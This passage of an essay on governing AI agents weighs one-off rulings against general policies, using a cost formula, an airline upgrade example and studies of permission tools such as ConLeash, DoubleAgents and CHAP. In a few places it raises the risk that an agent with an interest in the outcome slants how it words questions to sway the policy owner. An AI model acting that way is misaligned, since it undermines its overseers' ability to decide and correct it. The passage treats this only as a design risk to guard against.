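The calculation measures everything in minutes of the owner's time:

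- $G$ is the time the owner needs to write a general answer.
- $c$ is the time the owner needs for one instance ruling.
- $r$ is the share of cases that the agent returns despite the general answer.
- $a$ is the agent's error rate when it applies the answer, and $b$ is the owner's error rate when ruling on cases.
- $L$ is the loss from one wrong outcome. If the owner's time costs $1 a minute, a mistake that costs the airline $50 has an $L$ of 50.

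Suppose the question comes up in $n$ cases. If the owner rules on all of them, each takes $c$ minutes and carries an average loss of $bL$, so the total cost is

$$n(c + bL).$$

With a general answer, the owner spends $G$ minutes once. The agent returns $rn$ cases, which cost the same as before, and handles the other $(1-r)n$ itself with an average loss of $aL$ each. The total cost is

$$G + rn(c + bL) + (1-r)n\,aL.$$

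The returned cases cost the same either way, so they cancel out. The general answer is cheaper if $G$ is less than $(1-r)n\,(c + bL - aL)$, which means that

$$n > \frac{G}{(1-r)\,[\,c-(a-b)L\,]}.$$

The square bracket is the net saving on each case the agent handles, which is the owner's $c$ minutes minus the harm from the agent's extra mistakes, measured in minutes. If that harm exceeds $c$, the bracket is negative and the general answer is never worthwhile, however many cases there are.

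Suppose a general answer takes an hour and a ruling takes five minutes, so $G = 60$ and $c = 5$. The agent returns a fifth of the cases ($r = 0.2$) and gets 4% of the rest wrong ($a = 0.04$), while the owner gets 1% wrong ($b = 0.01$). If each mistake loses 50 minutes ($L = 50$), the agent's extra errors add 1.5 minutes per case it decides. The bracket is 3.5, and the general answer saves time overall from the 22nd case. It never saves time once $L$ passes about 167, because the extra errors then lose more than five minutes per case the agent decides.

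The general answer may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this, and the agent wrongly decides 40 cases before anyone notices. That adds an average loss of $0.05 \times 40 \times L$, or 100 minutes when $L$ is 50, which is more than the time it took to write the answer. The general answer then saves time overall only from the 58th case.

| Loss per mistake, in owner-minutes | First case at which a general answer pays | The same, with a 5% risk that the answer is wrong |
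|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22nd | 58th |
| 100 | 38th | 163rd |
| 150 | 151st | 901st |
| 170 | Never | Never |

On these numbers, checking is a good use of the owner's time. When a mistake wastes 50 minutes, another half-hour spent testing the answer saves more time than it takes if it lowers the risk of a wrong answer from 5% to below 3.5%.

The result depends heavily on the agent's error rate, which nobody has measured for an agent applying a policy owner's answers. The classifier in Yan's study missed 14% of the tools that a rule covered, on a deliberately difficult set. With an error rate that high, a general answer would never save time overall if each mistake wasted more than about 38 minutes. If the owner hedges so much that the agent returns 80% of cases instead of 20%, a general answer starts to save time at the 86th case instead of the 22nd.

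An owner who is tired or badly informed may also make more mistakes than the agent. In that case $b$ is larger than $a$, and higher stakes favour the general answer.

The owner rarely knows $n$, and the formula leaves out the customer's waiting time, which a general answer shortens. It also leaves out the effort of checking the agent's work and the agent's power to influence the owner through its wording of the question. Returned cases are probably harder than average, so five minutes may be too little for them. Finally, the formula doesn't account for what people learn from rulings, which can make a later general answer quicker to write and more likely to be right.

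### Letting the owner choose how far a ruling reaches

Between one case and a whole class there are usually several sensible stopping points. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and offers the user a choice of them. It works like this:

1. The agent tries to use a tool, for example to read the file `/project/src/lib/utils.py`.
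2. A language model summarizes the request under four headings: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the tool does, such as read, write or delete.
3. A logic program compares the summary with the user's earlier approvals. If one of them covers the request under all four headings, the tool runs without a prompt.
4. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user and offers approvals of different widths, such as this file, its folder, or the whole `src` directory.
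5. ConLeash stores the choice as a rule and asks again when a request goes beyond it.

Users can also state bans in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients, and no later approval overrides these bans.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, and it made the expected decision at 98.2% of the steps. A language model wrote the sequences, and the expected decisions came from simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the score measures only how well the program follows its design. A user might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. In a second test, on 50 real work sessions from six developers, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that, by its own definition, went beyond an earlier approval.

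The evidence about people comes from a study in which 16 participants each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". With ConLeash, participants gave a standing approval in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Those approvals let 41.9% of tool calls run without another prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

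The sample was only 16 people. Even if they had been chosen at random from all users, a result of 15 out of 16 would be compatible with a true preference rate of only about 70%, and they were in fact recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. One of the researchers sat in on every session by video, and participants may have been more careful than usual. Before the study, 13 of them said they use "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, yet they rarely chose it with the ordinary prompt. If ConLeash shows several standing approvals where the ordinary prompt shows one, that alone could make people choose them more often.

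Still, the result is consistent with Yan's study, where participants mostly chose "ask first" when they had to set rules for broad categories in advance. People seem readier to commit to a rule when they have a case in front of them and can pick a narrow scope. The two studies differ too much to estimate how much readier.

An airline could offer its policy owner a similar choice for Ivan Rossi's request to upgrade and then change his flight:

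- Allow it for this booking only.
- Allow same-day flight changes for anyone who has paid to upgrade to economy and hasn't flown yet.
- Allow any flight change that an ordinary economy ticket would allow.
- Treat an upgraded ticket as economy for every purpose, including bags and refunds.

Listing the scopes is easier for files than for bookings, because a folder contains its files by definition, so the next wider scope is obvious. Nothing in Rossi's booking determines whether the next wider rule should drop "same day" or "economy", and choosing between them is already an interpretation of the policy. The agent shouldn't write the list on its own, because whoever writes the options can steer the answer. The owner, or someone with no interest in the outcome, could draw up the scopes once for each clause.

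### Attaching examples to a general answer

A general answer can come with examples of cases it must and must not cover. OpenAI's coding agent Codex checks such examples when it loads a rule, so the author can catch a mistake before the rule takes effect. The author can also run a test command to see which rules match a particular instruction and what they would decide about it.

Suppose the airline's policy owner drafts the answer "For flight changes, a ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now" and tests it on four invented customers.

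| Customer | What the owner wants | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Has paid to upgrade to economy and wants a nonstop the same day | Move the flight | Moves it, because the ticket is now economy |
| Has done the same but wants to fly a day later | Move the flight | Moves it, because the date makes no difference |
| Has upgraded to business and wants to cancel for a refund | Return the case | Doesn't cover it, because this isn't a flight change |
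| Has upgraded to economy but has asked how to go back to basic economy afterwards | Return the case | Moves the flight |

The draft fails on the last customer, so the owner has to add a condition before issuing it. Without the example, the owner might not have found the gap until the agent had moved many flights.

The third customer shows why the owner should tell the agent to return any case that an answer doesn't cover, and not to treat the gap as a refusal.

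Codex can run this kind of test reliably because it compares words with a pattern. The airline would have to ask a language model to apply the sentence to each example, preferably several times, and passing four examples is weak evidence that the model will get a fifth right. Examples can also mislead an agent that copies the outcome of the most similar-looking one, as models did in the tests with past refund decisions, so each example should state the fact that decides it.

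Once there are several answers, two may conflict. Codex applies the strictest rule that matches, so a ban overrides a requirement to ask, which overrides a permission. ConLeash generally applies the most specific rule, and asks the user if equally specific rules conflict.

The difference matters for the woman whom the airline moved to basic economy by mistake. A general rule forbids changes to basic-economy flights, but an exception allows her to change hers. She can use that exception only if the agent follows the most specific rule rather than the strictest. An airline that writes exceptions therefore needs its agent to follow the most specific rule, except where the airline has a ban that nothing should override.

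### Turning a ruling into policy

Some software turns the owner's rulings into general answers automatically. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, built an agent that organizes a series of academic talks by email, following a list of written policies. In their walkthrough, a speaker asks to present over Zoom, and no policy mentions remote talks. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

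1. The agent notices that its policies don't cover the request and stops.
2. It asks the organizer whether to confirm Zoom or insist on a visit.
3. The organizer types "Zoom is allowed", and the agent drafts a reply for approval.
4. The agent records the decision and adds a policy that allows Zoom when speakers request it.
5. When another speaker asks about Zoom, the agent applies the policy without asking.

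The organizer's one short decision has become a rule. The organizer probably meant it as one, because "Zoom is allowed" already sounds general. In another example from Long and colleagues, the organizer tells the agent that an in-person talk is preferable because the audience may be large. Elsewhere, they describe a preference for in-person attendance becoming a policy that remote participation is "not preferred", with no mention of audience size. If the agent stored the organizer's decision about the talk in that form, it would wrongly discourage a remote talk to ten people. An airline that copied this method should show the policy owner the proposed rule and the reason for it before the agent uses the rule.

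The method also depends on the agent noticing when its policies don't cover a case. Long and colleagues tested this on 100 emails. GPT-4o correctly judged whether to ask the organizer 79% of the time without examples, and 93% of the time with both examples and the current policies. The remaining errors include both needless questions and the more dangerous cases where the agent missed a gap.

A stored policy helps only if the agent finds it when it matters. In a test on 30 scheduling situations, o4-mini scored 0.70 at picking the relevant policies when it was given a summary of the situation, and 0.27 or less when it was given rawer information. A score of 1 would mean it picked all the relevant policies and no others. The model is old by now, and newer ones may do better.

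Ten people used the system on two consecutive days, and their average rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. They grew more comfortable letting the agent draft emails, but stayed wary of letting it send a request for clarification without their approval. Long and colleagues also ran three real deployments of 4 to 12 days with two organizers, who approved every action. The deployments therefore can't show what would happen if the agent applied its new policies unsupervised. All these tests involved scheduling, where a bad policy usually causes embarrassment rather than serious harm.

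DoubleAgents also lets the organizer rehearse with language models playing the speakers, so that weeks of correspondence take minutes. One participant said the simulated speakers raised problems such as funding and rescheduling, which prompted new policies. A policy owner could use rehearsals to find gaps before real customers do. But someone has to write the simulated customers, and will probably leave out situations nobody has thought of. One of the two organizers still met surprises in real correspondence and went back to simulation afterwards.

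### Answering "decide case by case"

Sometimes no general answer will do, and the policy owner can say so. Shahid and colleagues include this option in one of their examples for CHAP, the draft standard for recording decisions by people and agents. An employee asks a company's question-answering agent whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. The policy doesn't say, so the agent asks the HR team to choose from three replies: yes, the same; no, different; or decide case by case. If nobody replies by the deadline, the agent proceeds as if the answer were "case by case".

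That is a sensible default because it doesn't commit the company to anything. The sample code also stores a reply only if somebody gave one, so an unanswered question doesn't create a policy.

In the example, someone in HR taps "yes, the same" within thirty seconds, and the agent uses that answer from then on. The standard is still a draft, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it needs testing in practice. The quick reply reduces $G$ in the formula to half a minute, so the answer is worth giving from the first case. But thirty seconds is hardly enough to check how the answer affects pay, notice periods or foster parents. It would be safer to use the quick reply for the employee's question but have it reviewed before the agent reuses it.

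"Decide case by case" doesn't save the owner any time on the cases, just as an "ask first" rule didn't for Yan's participants. If the agent returns every case, $r$ is 1 and the general answer never recovers the time spent writing it. It can still prevent mistakes, because it forbids the agent to guess or to extend an earlier ruling. The owner should say which cases it covers and when they will review it, or it may stay in force only because nobody has written a rule.

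A general answer can also settle who decides and leave the decision open. In another of the examples for CHAP, a motor insurer's agent takes a call about a collision, and the caller mentions that he was driving to his mother's funeral. Under the insurer's rules, such claims go to a senior handler within four hours, whatever the amount. The agent only has to recognize the bereavement, and the handler decides how it should affect the claim. The airline could likewise refer passengers with a dying parent to a person if it doesn't want to write an exception for them.

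### Ruling first and generalizing later

An owner who isn't sure how often a question will come up can start with instance rulings and write the general answer after several similar cases. With the numbers used above and a loss of 50 minutes per mistake, each case takes 2.8 minutes more on average without a general answer than with one, including time lost to mistakes. Ruling on the first five cases therefore adds 14 minutes. That is worth it if what the owner learns lowers the risk of a wrong general answer from 5% to below about 4.3%, or if the question then stops coming up, because the owner never has to spend the hour on a general answer.

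An owner who has no idea how many cases will come could rule on each one until the extra cost of doing so reaches the cost of a general answer, which here takes about 21 cases, and then give the general answer. The extra cost would be at most about double what it would have been if the owner had known the number in advance. A count of past bookings would usually lead to a better decision.

The procedure could look like this:

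1. The owner rules on each case and records the reason and the facts that decided it. For now, the airline keeps these notes out of the agent's later conversations, so that the agent doesn't treat them as precedents.
2. Software groups similar rulings and alerts the owner after, say, the fifth.
3. The owner drafts a general answer, attaches the rulings as examples, and tests it on some past bookings picked at random.
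4. If a ruling doesn't fit the draft, the owner decides whether the ruling or the draft is wrong.
5. The agent starts using the answer. The owner sees the returned cases and a sample of the others.

The fourth step needs the owner's judgement. In one version of Li and colleagues' definition, an ideal generalization is the smallest set of rules that would reproduce every earlier decision. For example, two permissions to read files in the same folder would become one permission for the folder. In practice, ConLeash offers the user a few candidates to choose from. A policy owner should also choose between candidates, because different rules can fit the same rulings equally well, as they did with the two fixes to the airline benchmark.

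Corrections to the agent's work can also show that a rule is missing. Shahid and colleagues suggest counting how often reviewers change an agent's drafts and recording whether each change replaced the agent's decision. If reviewers mostly reword refusals, the agent needs help with its tone, but if they keep changing refusals to approvals under the same clause, the clause probably needs an interpretation. Shahid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent, so the owner should treat a run of corrections as a reason to review the clause without simply adopting the reviewers' decisions as the new rule.

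Waiting is a poor idea when many people ask the same question at once. If a storm leads a thousand passengers to ask it in one afternoon, the policy owner should answer early, limit the answer to that day, and revise it later.

### Matching the design to the question

The table applies these considerations to five features of a question. Its recommendations follow from the arguments and the invented calculation, and nobody has tested them as a set.

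| Feature of the question | Suitable design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Frequency:* it comes up often | General answer | Many cases share the cost of writing and testing it |
| *Frequency:* it is rare, or nobody knows | Instance ruling with a recorded reason | The owner may never recover the time that a general answer takes |
| *Stakes:* a mistake costs little | General answer | The agent's extra mistakes cost less than the owner's time |
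| *Stakes:* a mistake costs a lot | Instance ruling, if the owner is more reliable than the agent | Beyond a certain loss, no number of cases makes up for the extra mistakes |
| *Reversibility:* the airline can undo a mistake | General answer with regular checks | Finding a mistake late still allows the airline to correct it |
| *Reversibility:* nobody can undo a mistake | Instance ruling, with software that blocks the action until the owner decides | Later checks come too late for the person affected |
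| *Clarity of facts:* a record shows them | General answer | The agent or the software can look up what it needs |
| *Clarity of facts:* they call for judgement | General answer with examples, and borderline cases returned | Examples narrow the range of disagreement, and the owner sees what is left |
| *Agent's interest:* it gains from one of the answers | Instance rulings at first, with the owner opening the record; then a general answer in the owner's own words | A slanted question does less damage while the answer covers only one case |

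When the rows favor different designs, the owner should look at the stakes first. If a question comes up often, a general answer can save more time than it took to write, but frequency can't make up for mistakes that do more harm per case than the answer saves. It often helps to split the question, with the owner giving a general answer for low-stakes, reversible cases and deciding the others individually.

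**The airline's upgrade clause.** Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 customers a year upgrade from basic economy and then ask to move their flight. If a mistake costs $50 and the other numbers above hold, a general answer recovers its cost in about seven months, even after accounting for the risk that it is wrong. The airline can often reverse a flight change before departure if there are still seats. The booking record shows the cabin and whether anyone has flown, but it may not show what the customer plans to do next. The agent benefits if the answer is yes.

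Most of this favours a general answer, but the agent's interest is a reason to rule on the first few bookings individually. The owner could then write:

> "For flight changes, a ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now. If we moved the customer to basic economy by mistake, go by the cabin they paid for. Return the case if the customer wants money back or has asked about undoing the upgrade, or if the booking has changed cabin more than once."

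This answer should include the four customers from the test as examples. It leaves refunds and bags for later. The agent can look up most of what it needs, but it has to learn from the conversation whether the customer has asked about undoing the upgrade, so a reviewer should check some of those conversations.

Shahid and colleagues also describe an invented case at a factory that fills containers with sterile medicine. An agent monitoring the equipment reports that the pressure in a sealed filling chamber fell to 8.2 millibars for six minutes, below the minimum of 10. Investigators attribute the drop to a temporary ventilation fault and find that the product was unaffected. Eight hours after the report, the site's Qualified Person, who is responsible for releasing batches, approves the batch for release.

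Such a decision should be rare, and releasing a contaminated batch could injure patients before anyone found out. The pressure reading is clear, but the cause of the drop isn't, and the cause determines whether the medicine is safe. Even if each ruling took eight hours of the owner's time at $1 a minute, the 3-point difference in error rates from the earlier example would make deciding the case better than giving a general answer once a mistake cost more than $16,000, and a contaminated batch would probably cost far more.

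The factory therefore needs an instance ruling. A general answer can still establish that nobody may release a batch after a pressure drop until the Qualified Person has decided, and software can enforce this. The approval should not become a rule that six minutes at 8.2 millibars is acceptable, because the next drop might look identical on the pressure record but come from a leak.
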